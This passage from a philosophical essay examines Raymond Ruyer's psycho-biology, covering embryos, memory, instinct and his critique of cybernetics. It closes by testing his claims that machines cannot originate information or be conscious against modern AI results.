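Ruyer extended the argument to the brain in a short passage of the 1946 book (p. 82). His brain tissue, he writes, is no more set in advance to produce one memory rather than another than young embryonic tissue is set to become a leg or a kidney. A situation evokes a memory as an inducer prompts an organ to form, and the memory then unfolds by its own dynamism. The adult brain would thus keep what embryologists call equipotentiality, the capacity of any region to take on the role of another, which the rest of the body loses as it develops.

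The American psychologist Karl Lashley had used the same word for rat brains. In experiments he published in 1929, he destroyed different amounts of the cortex in different places and ran the animals through mazes. In a difficult maze with eight blind alleys, the number of errors correlated with the amount of cortex lost at about 0.75. The location of the damage made little difference. Lashley concluded that the cortex works as a mass in such tasks and that its parts can stand in for one another.

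It is safer to treat Lashley's results with rats as support for the later version of Ruyer's argument, in *Néo-finalisme*, than to read them into his book of 1946. Vaillant counts Lashley among the researchers whose work Ruyer used, but the discussions of the equipotential brain that Fruteau de Laclos and ODI Philosophy cite come from *Néo-finalisme*. In the 1946 passage, Ruyer relies on embryos and on the ordinary experience of remembering.

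Lashley's findings support Ruyer's conclusion less than they seem to. Rats find their way through a maze by sight, touch, smell and the feel of their own movements, so a larger wound may simply deprive them of more kinds of information. Lashley also found that rats without the visual cortex could no longer tell patterns apart, so the regions of the cortex are not interchangeable for every task. He did not draw a conclusion like Ruyer's either. *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (Lashley, 1930) begins from the near-general agreement among psychologists that the final explanation of behaviour lies in the body, above all in the nervous system.

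Better evidence for Ruyer's comparison came in 2000, when Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported on ferrets in which they had redirected nerve fibres from the eye, soon after birth, to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The grown animals responded to light through this region as if they were seeing it. Brain tissue can therefore change its role according to what reaches it, much as Spemann's grafts did. But the signals that cause this change in the brain travel along nerves, and the rerouting works better in younger animals.

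### Memory without traces

Ruyer's account of both embryo and brain depends on a theory of memory that he took partly from Samuel Butler. In *Life and Habit* (1878), Butler argued that heredity is memory. In his view, a chick builds its beak as a pianist plays a familiar piece, without thinking, because its ancestors have done it so often. Butler believed that one generation can inherit what the previous one learned, and that the memory is stored in the cells as a physical change. Fruteau de Laclos explains that Ruyer agreed that heredity is memory but denied that this memory is physically recorded.

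The idea was less eccentric in France than in England or America. Gabel, in *From evolutionary theory to philosophy of history*, notes that well into the 1940s many French biologists rejected both Mendel's genetics and Darwinism and believed that organisms inherit acquired characteristics.

As evidence, Ruyer pointed to embryos that retrace their ancestors' history (pp. 58–59). A young flatfish has an eye on each side of its head until one migrates to the other side. Mammal embryos fold as if around a store of yolk that is no longer there. Ruyer thought the embryo keeps old stages mostly where they have become useful steps in building the new body, so it does not merely repeat the past. The process therefore looked to him like a mind at work, which remembers by adapting what it knows.

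These cases show that an organism carries its history with it, but inherited genes can carry that history too. Humans, for example, still have broken remains of genes for making egg yolk. Samrakandi sees support for Ruyer in recent reports that worms and mice pass on learned responses to smells, though the results in mice remain disputed. In worms, researchers have traced several inherited responses to small RNA molecules in the germ cells, which are physical traces of the kind Ruyer thought impossible.

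Ruyer himself noticed the most awkward fact for his theory. An embryo can recover after a biologist has cut it in half, yet it cannot repair the slightest change in a gene (p. 62). He saw no theoretical reason why a memory outside space should fail to correct so small an accident. He suggested a practical reason, that the memory needs a first set of chemical tools before it can make the others. But some mutations do more than damage a tool. A fruit fly with a certain altered gene grows a well-formed leg where its antenna should be. Ruyer could say that the gene has called up the wrong theme, but then genes determine much of what he had introduced the theme to determine.

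Henri Bergson had already denied that the brain stores memories. In *Matter and Memory* (1896) he compared mind and brain to a coat and the nail on which it hangs. The coat falls if the nail is pulled out, but this doesn't make the nail part of the coat. Ruyer agreed that there were no stored traces but objected to separating mind from brain. For Bergson, life and memory are a current that has to get around the obstacle of matter. Ruyer held that the brain fully expresses the forms that guide it, and Fruteau de Laclos finds this objection to Bergson already in *La conscience et le corps* (pp. 105–107). It was easier to make in 1937, when Ruyer treated mind and brain as one thing. Once he had placed themes outside space and time, he too had to explain how something absent from the brain gets into it.

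Neuroscientists have since learned to find and manipulate memory traces, or engrams. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory marked the cells in a mouse's hippocampus that were active while it learned to fear a box. When they later switched on those cells with light, the mouse froze in a different box where nothing had hurt it. The following year the group marked the cells that were active in a harmless box and switched them on while giving the mouse shocks somewhere else. The mouse then feared the harmless box, which showed that the researchers had changed what it remembered by acting on particular cells.

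Ruyer's late essay contains an argument that could answer the first of these experiments. He writes that an extraterrestrial scientist could release a flood of childhood memories in some human brains with a few milligrams of vanillin, but would be wrong to conclude that the vanillin contained them. Likewise, the light might only prompt the mouse's memory. The false memory is harder to explain this way, because a defender of Ruyer would have to add that the theme outside space changed to match what the researchers did to the cells. Nothing rules this out, but if the theme always changes with the tissue, it explains nothing that the tissue doesn't already explain.

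The physical theory is also unfinished. In 2025 Marco Uytiepo and colleagues used electron microscopes to reconstruct the connections of hippocampal cells that had taken part in learning. They expected cells that fired together to form connections with one another, but these cells were not much more likely to connect with one another than with other cells. Many had instead formed contact points that each reached several other cells. Other researchers have found that the set of cells active in a familiar place can shift over days while the animal's behaviour stays the same. A follower of Ruyer may fairly compare this to a melody that survives a change of players, but most neuroscientists would look for what persists in the changing relations among the cells.

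### Instinct

Vaillant explains that, for Ruyer, chemists did not vindicate mechanism by isolating the substance that sets off a process, because the process contains so much more than the substance. A simple inducer contains nothing of the eye or brain whose development it triggers, just as the trembling of a web contains nothing of how the spider runs out to seize and wrap its prey.

Ruyer distinguished between a cause and a signal, and thought that hormones work as signals (pp. 210–211). The plant hormone auxin makes a stem grow upwards and a root grow downwards. Adrenaline speeds up the heart, halts the stomach, releases sugar from the liver and makes the blood clot more readily. Ruyer argued that these effects are united by their meaning, since they all prepare the body for a crisis, and that no chemical property of adrenaline could unite them.

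Ruyer was right that the link between signal and effect is arbitrary. The molecular biologist Jacques Monod emphasized the same fact in 1970 but drew the opposite conclusion. Almost any molecule can come to control almost any process, given a suitable receptor, so evolution could connect them in whatever way proved useful. Adrenaline has different effects because organs carry different receptors for it. Those effects fit together because animals in which they did survived more often, and no organ needs to recognize that there is a crisis.

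Ruyer made his boldest claim about insects that build together (pp. 171–172). No single worker has seen or planned the whole nest, so he thought something of the "idea" of the whole must enter each worker's limited mind at the moment it acts. He made the same claim about the cells that build an organ, and was willing to call this influence telepathic, provided it passes from the whole to its members and not from one member to another. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé offered a simpler explanation of termite building. Each termite responds to what the others have already built, so they keep adding earth to a small heap until it becomes a pillar. The termites coordinate their work through the unfinished nest, without needing any idea of the whole.

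Biologists have since learned to alter an instinct by changing a gene. In 2005 Ebru Demir and Barry Dickson gave female fruit flies the male form of a single gene, and the females began to court other females with most of the male routine. A defender of Ruyer can say that the gene is one more simple signal with a complex effect. But researchers can now study the rest of the cause too, because they have identified many of the nerve cells on which the routine depends and can start or stop parts of it by acting on those cells.

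Ruyer's wider view of instinct holds up better against these findings. In 1946 he compared organs to tools, because both are defined by their purpose, and compared the cells that build an organ to a bird following its instincts. He set out the full series in 1952, with an example that ODI Philosophy retells: the body stores fat, a squirrel stores nuts, and people preserve meat in cans. All three meet the same need, the first inside the body and each of the others further outside it. A Darwinian can accept this continuity without accepting that a theme runs through it.

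In a 1947 note on the state of biological philosophy in France, Georges Canguilhem welcomed *Éléments de psycho-biologie* as an important event. Canguilhem, a philosopher who had also trained as a doctor, had published his study of the normal and the pathological in 1943 and knew Wolff's work well. According to Žukauskaitė's *Raymond Ruyer* (2025), he thought Ruyer's book helped French philosophy overcome its "oblivion of life".

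## How psycho-biology prepared the critique of cybernetics, 1946–1954

In the early 1950s Ruyer used arguments he had based on embryos to criticize cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had introduced in 1948 as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. The physicist Louis de Broglie (1951), in *Sens philosophique et portée pratique de la cybernétique*, called cybernetics fashionable and thought it might bring new ideas to physiology, psychology and perhaps sociology. Ruyer published an article on cybernetics and information in 1952 and a book, *La cybernétique et l'origine de l'information*, in 1954.

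According to Gagnon's *Que reste-t-il de la théologie à l'âge électronique ?* (2013), Ruyer thought cybernetic explanations reach their limit sooner for information than for life in general. An embryologist can always hope to find another chemical step, but a message seems to need a sender.

### Feedback and information

In 1943 Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that negative feedback explains purposeful behaviour. A homing missile keeps comparing its course with the position of its target and steers to reduce the difference. They thought that a person reaching for a glass does much the same. They cited patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings the glass to the mouth, like a badly adjusted steering mechanism. As Claparède-Petitpierre explains, the three men believed that feedback made the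 idea of intention obsolete.

Wiener and the engineer Claude Shannon also gave "information" an exact meaning. Triclot, in *Information et entropie*, traces their 1948 definition to practical problems in communications engineering. A message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a message that picks out one of eight equally likely possibilities carries three bits, whatever its content. The average for a source, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, has the same form as entropy in physics, and Wiener treated information as a measure of order, the opposite of entropy.

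Ruyer asked where information comes from. He started from Wiener's admission that no operation on a message can increase the information it carries from its source. An amplifier, for example, can make a whisper louder without adding a word to it. Ruyer called this the "principle of the conservation of information" and compared a computer that created information to a simple machine that created work.

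*Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence*, on the blog footnotes2plato, quotes Ruyer's main illustration (p. 7 of the English translation). A telephone receiver cannot start talking on its own, and static at one end of the line will not gradually become a message at the other. Human beings have to supply the messages. Ruyer argued that if human beings were machines of the same type, we could not understand how anyone ever sent one.

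Ruyer concluded that information enters the world through conscious beings, who take up a meaning and put it into words or things. But he wrote that a speaker is neither "an absolute origin" of information nor a mere organ of transmission (p. 5), because themes inspire what the speaker says.

### From embryos to machines

Ruyer had prepared most of this critique before he wrote about cybernetics. In *Éléments de psycho-biologie* he illustrated the difference between true forms and aggregates with a bed of limestone (p. 20). The limestone obeys ordinary physical laws, but it does not follow that the billions of molluscs whose shells formed it had no lives of their own. A machine is also an aggregate, but somebody arranged its parts for a purpose, as the builder did with the house in Ruyer's 1939 article. According to Blanchard's *Ruyer et le transhumanisme* (2016), Ruyer expressed this difference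 in his writing on cybernetics by calling the machine's activity "framed" and its designer's activity "framing".

Ruyer also used the example of a watermill, which Gagnon (2017), in *Ruyer and Simondon on Technological Inventiveness and Form Outlasting Its Medium*, cites from the book's second edition. A current can turn the wheel because all the water moves in the same direction, but it will never repair the mill, let alone produce the miller. This is a good argument against the view that a one-way flow is enough to explain organisation, but a weaker one against biologists, who explain a cell's repairs by many different molecules that act on one another in different ways.

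Ruyer's view of messages goes back to his 1937 account of the visual field. In *La lecture et ses implications*, Ruyer (1966) later applied the regress of inner viewers to reading and concluded that a reader must have many words present at once. Gagnon adds that although a less expected message gives its receiver more information, the sender finds it the obvious thing to say because she knows what she means. Shannon's measure depends on the probabilities of the possible messages and does not cover what it is to mean one of them. Since Shannon said openly that he had left meaning out, this is a reason not to use his theory as a theory of mind, rather than an error in it.

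The embryo became more important to Ruyer's case once he had a conservation principle under which no mechanism creates information. In 1946 he had argued that a single cell is too small to hold the structure of a whole animal. He could now add that if the adult has more order than the egg, the added order must come from something other than a mechanism. In 1954 he described genes as "modulators", which affect how a theme takes shape without containing a plan of it (p. 89).

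A complicated result does not always contain more information than its instructions. In the 1960s the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed measuring the information in a pattern by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure, an endlessly detailed figure drawn by a few lines of code contains hardly more information than the code. An embryo also takes in materials and signals from its surroundings, so Ruyer cannot show that the egg has too little information to produce the adult by comparing their visible structures.

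Ruyer's best-known remark about genetics is probably later than 1954. He compared the "stored" genetic program to a book that everyone calls extremely interesting but nobody has ever managed to read (p. 174). The remark seems to come from the material he added for the second edition of 1967. By then biologists had worked out how triplets of DNA letters specify the amino acids in proteins, so they could decode the sequence, but they could not predict an animal from it.

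Ruyer had also argued in 1946 that an inducer or a hormone can call up a response without containing it. The modulators of 1954 have the same role, and in 1964 he extended the idea to behaviour. Claparède-Petitpierre illustrates it by contrasting a tap on the knee, which produces one fixed movement, with a kick, which a dog may escape by running, jumping or swimming. For Ruyer, the theme is escape, and the animal finds the movements. He pointed out that an insect that has lost several legs immediately begins to coordinate the remaining ones in a new way.

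Machines can now do something similar. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues damaged a six-legged robot, which found a new way of walking in under two minutes. It tried gaits from a large collection that a program had prepared in simulation and kept the fastest. An observer could fairly say that walking was the theme and the robot found the movements. But the researchers had chosen the theme, and Ruyer's case came to depend on this difference.

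### A thermostat and an embryo

An old-fashioned thermostat shows the difference. It contains a strip of two metals, one of which expands more than the other when heated. As the room warms, the strip bends away from an electrical contact and the heating goes off. As the room cools, the strip straightens, touches the contact and turns the heating on again. If someone sets the dial to 35 degrees by mistake, the thermostat keeps the room at 35 as reliably as it would have kept it at 20. As Blanchard explains Ruyer's view, a regulator like this can maintain a norm but cannot aim at one, because it works part by part and moment by moment and never has itself in view as a whole.

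When Driesch squeezed a sea-urchin embryo between glass plates, he pushed its cells out of order, but it still developed normally. Like a thermostat, it corrected a deviation, though nobody had set its target. An embryo also builds the regulators that the animal will use later. A human embryo forms the part of the brain that will keep the body near 37 degrees, and it must do so without that part's help. In *Néo-finalisme*, Ruyer called it indisputable that an organism builds its nervous system before using it. He concluded that purposive activity cannot begin with the brain, whether an animal's or that of an engineer who designs thermostats.

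A Darwinian would agree that no engineer set the embryo's target and would say that natural selection did. Ruyer also thought the target came from elsewhere, but from the potential. Blanchard notes that Ruyer saw no essential difference between biological and technical norms here, because working parts have to receive their norm in either case. But Ruyer thought the embryo takes up its norm itself, while the thermostat needs a person to do this. Successful correction alone cannot show that the embryo does so, because the thermostat also corrects successfully.

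### Reading cybernetics in reverse

Ruyer thought the cyberneticians had the order of explanation backwards. They had watched living beings regulate themselves, built machines that copied the outward result, and then used the machines to explain the living beings. Gagnon (2024), in *Ruyer and His Elements Towards a Metaphysics of Information's Origination*, calls this a "model inversion", in which people start from the idea that the brain thinks and end with the idea that thought is nothing but brain. For Ruyer, mechanical feedback is a reduced version of the fuller feedback he found in learning. Someone learning to ride a bicycle must build a new feedback circuit, guided by an idea of riding well, before she can rely on it to correct her.

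However, the order in which people discover two things doesn't settle which explains the other. People built pumps long before William Harvey worked out the circulation of the blood, but the heart is still a pump. Ruyer's objection succeeds only if the copy lacks something that helps the original function, so it depends on his earlier arguments about wholes and themes. Gagnon reports Alix Veilhan's view that in writing on cybernetics Ruyer was developing his own project more than debating Wiener or Shannon. The origins of his arguments support her view, although he did take the conservation principle from Wiener.

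Ruyer also accepted much of the new technology. He granted that a signal can travel without loss and that an automatic device can avoid an obstacle better than a person can. Woodward (2023), in *Raymond Ruyer Test Drives a Tesla*, quotes Ruyer's description of a car that steers by radar or photoelectric cells, which is close to how self-driving cars work. Ruyer thought engineers might come ever closer to a car whose driver only had to press a button marked "Maximum speed according to the circumstances".

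Ruyer distinguished this "effective" cybernetics from the philosophy that people had attached to it (p. 137), and hoped it would free the brain from drudgery as engines had begun to free the muscles (p. 8). He underestimated what machines could do, and found it hard to imagine them succeeding at chess, translation or crosswords, all of which they now do very well.

### Can a machine originate information?

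The claim that machines cannot originate information is different from the claim that they are not conscious. A machine might produce something new without feeling anything, and a conscious animal might never produce anything new.

Wiener's rule supports the first claim less than Ruyer supposed. In its modern form, it applies to a source X, a message Y about X, and a result Z that a machine computes from Y alone. Z then contains no more information about X than Y does, or in symbols *I*(X;Z) ≤ *I*(X;Y). The rule doesn't prevent a machine from gaining new information by measuring the world, or from producing new patterns by chance. Ten tosses of a fair coin yield ten new bits by Shannon's measure. Ruyer would call them noise, and he would be right that chance alone does not produce a message.

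Chance combined with selection can do more. Suppose a process makes 1,024 random variants of a design and keeps the one that works best. Choosing one out of 1,024 takes ten bits, and the survivor now reflects something about the conditions in which it worked. If the process copies the survivor with small changes and chooses again, it can keep accumulating such information, although no part of it understands the design. In 2006 NASA flew an antenna shaped like a bent paperclip. Engineers had specified the performance they wanted, and a program found the shape in this way.

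Ruyer argued against Darwin that selection only eliminates. According to Gagnon, he adapted an old objection that selection explains why ill-adapted forms disappear but not how good ones are invented. The objection would be strong if selection acted only once on a finished stock, but survivors reproduce with new variations, so each round of selection starts from the forms that survived the last.

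He could also reply that all this is blind copying, in which nothing grasps what it copies. He came closest to saying this in *La lecture et ses implications*, where he treated a translating machine's "reading" as mere matching, like a key in a lock. A postman reads "Meurte-et-Moselle" correctly despite the missing "h" in Meurthe, but a combination lock stays shut if one letter is wrong. Language models now correct such mistakes easily from the surrounding words. Ruyer could then only reply that no whole is present to the model while it does so. He also said that the real author of a machine's poem is the reader, who gives it a meaning.

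A reader can supply meaning that a loose poem lacks, but cannot make a faulty proof correct. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how long a certain logic problem takes to solve. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that its model had found the core algorithm without human input. OpenAI's disproof came with a computer-checked proof, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Ruyer's first claim is false if originating information includes finding mathematical results that nobody had put into the machine.

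Ruyer's appeal to the builder can still explain why the machine was searching for proofs. People built it, trained it on mathematics that other people had written, and decided that a correct proof was worth having, but they did not supply the proof. If the machine only unpacked a proof already implicit in the axioms, then human mathematicians don't originate anything either.

footnotes2plato defends Ruyer by calling language models relays, which produce new patterns but no new meaning, and cites a 2024 finding by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues that models deteriorate when researchers repeatedly train them on their own output. This depends on whether anything checks the output. In 2017 the company DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero only the rules of Go and let it learn by playing against itself. After three days it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. The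 rules determined who had won each game, as a proof checker determines whether a proof is valid.

Ruyer's own biology also makes the first claim awkward. If only human consciousness originates information, an embryo cannot do so, yet he had spent years arguing that it acquires order from a theme. Gagnon partly agrees with François Bonsack, who criticised the restriction to human beings at a symposium on information in 1965. Ruyer can avoid the difficulty by attributing primary consciousness to the embryo. But he must then define information as something a consciousness grasps, and the first claim comes to depend on the argument that machines cannot originate information because they are not conscious.

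### Are machines conscious?

Proofs and games cannot decide this second claim, because they show what a machine produces. For Ruyer, consciousness is the presence of a whole to itself, and he never thought an observer could see it directly in a performance. Woodward suggests that Ruyer might have admitted defeat if his car had gone for a drive by itself, just for fun. But a programmer could make a car take drives at odd hours, and its owner would still not know whether it enjoyed them.

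Ruyer did not rule out that people could build something conscious. In the 1930s he had held that a complete reproduction of a body's linkages would reproduce its consciousness, and Gagnon (2016), in *Ruyer, la pensée de l'espace et la métaphore fondatrice de la connaissance*, reports Laurent Meslet's view that Ruyer never gave this up. A computer that matches a person's answers does not reproduce those linkages, so Ruyer could deny that it is conscious without contradicting himself. In the 1964 book that Claparède-Petitpierre discusses, Ruyer took seriously a "mixed automaton", part living conscious network and part auxiliary machinery, which he thought very nearly described a human being.
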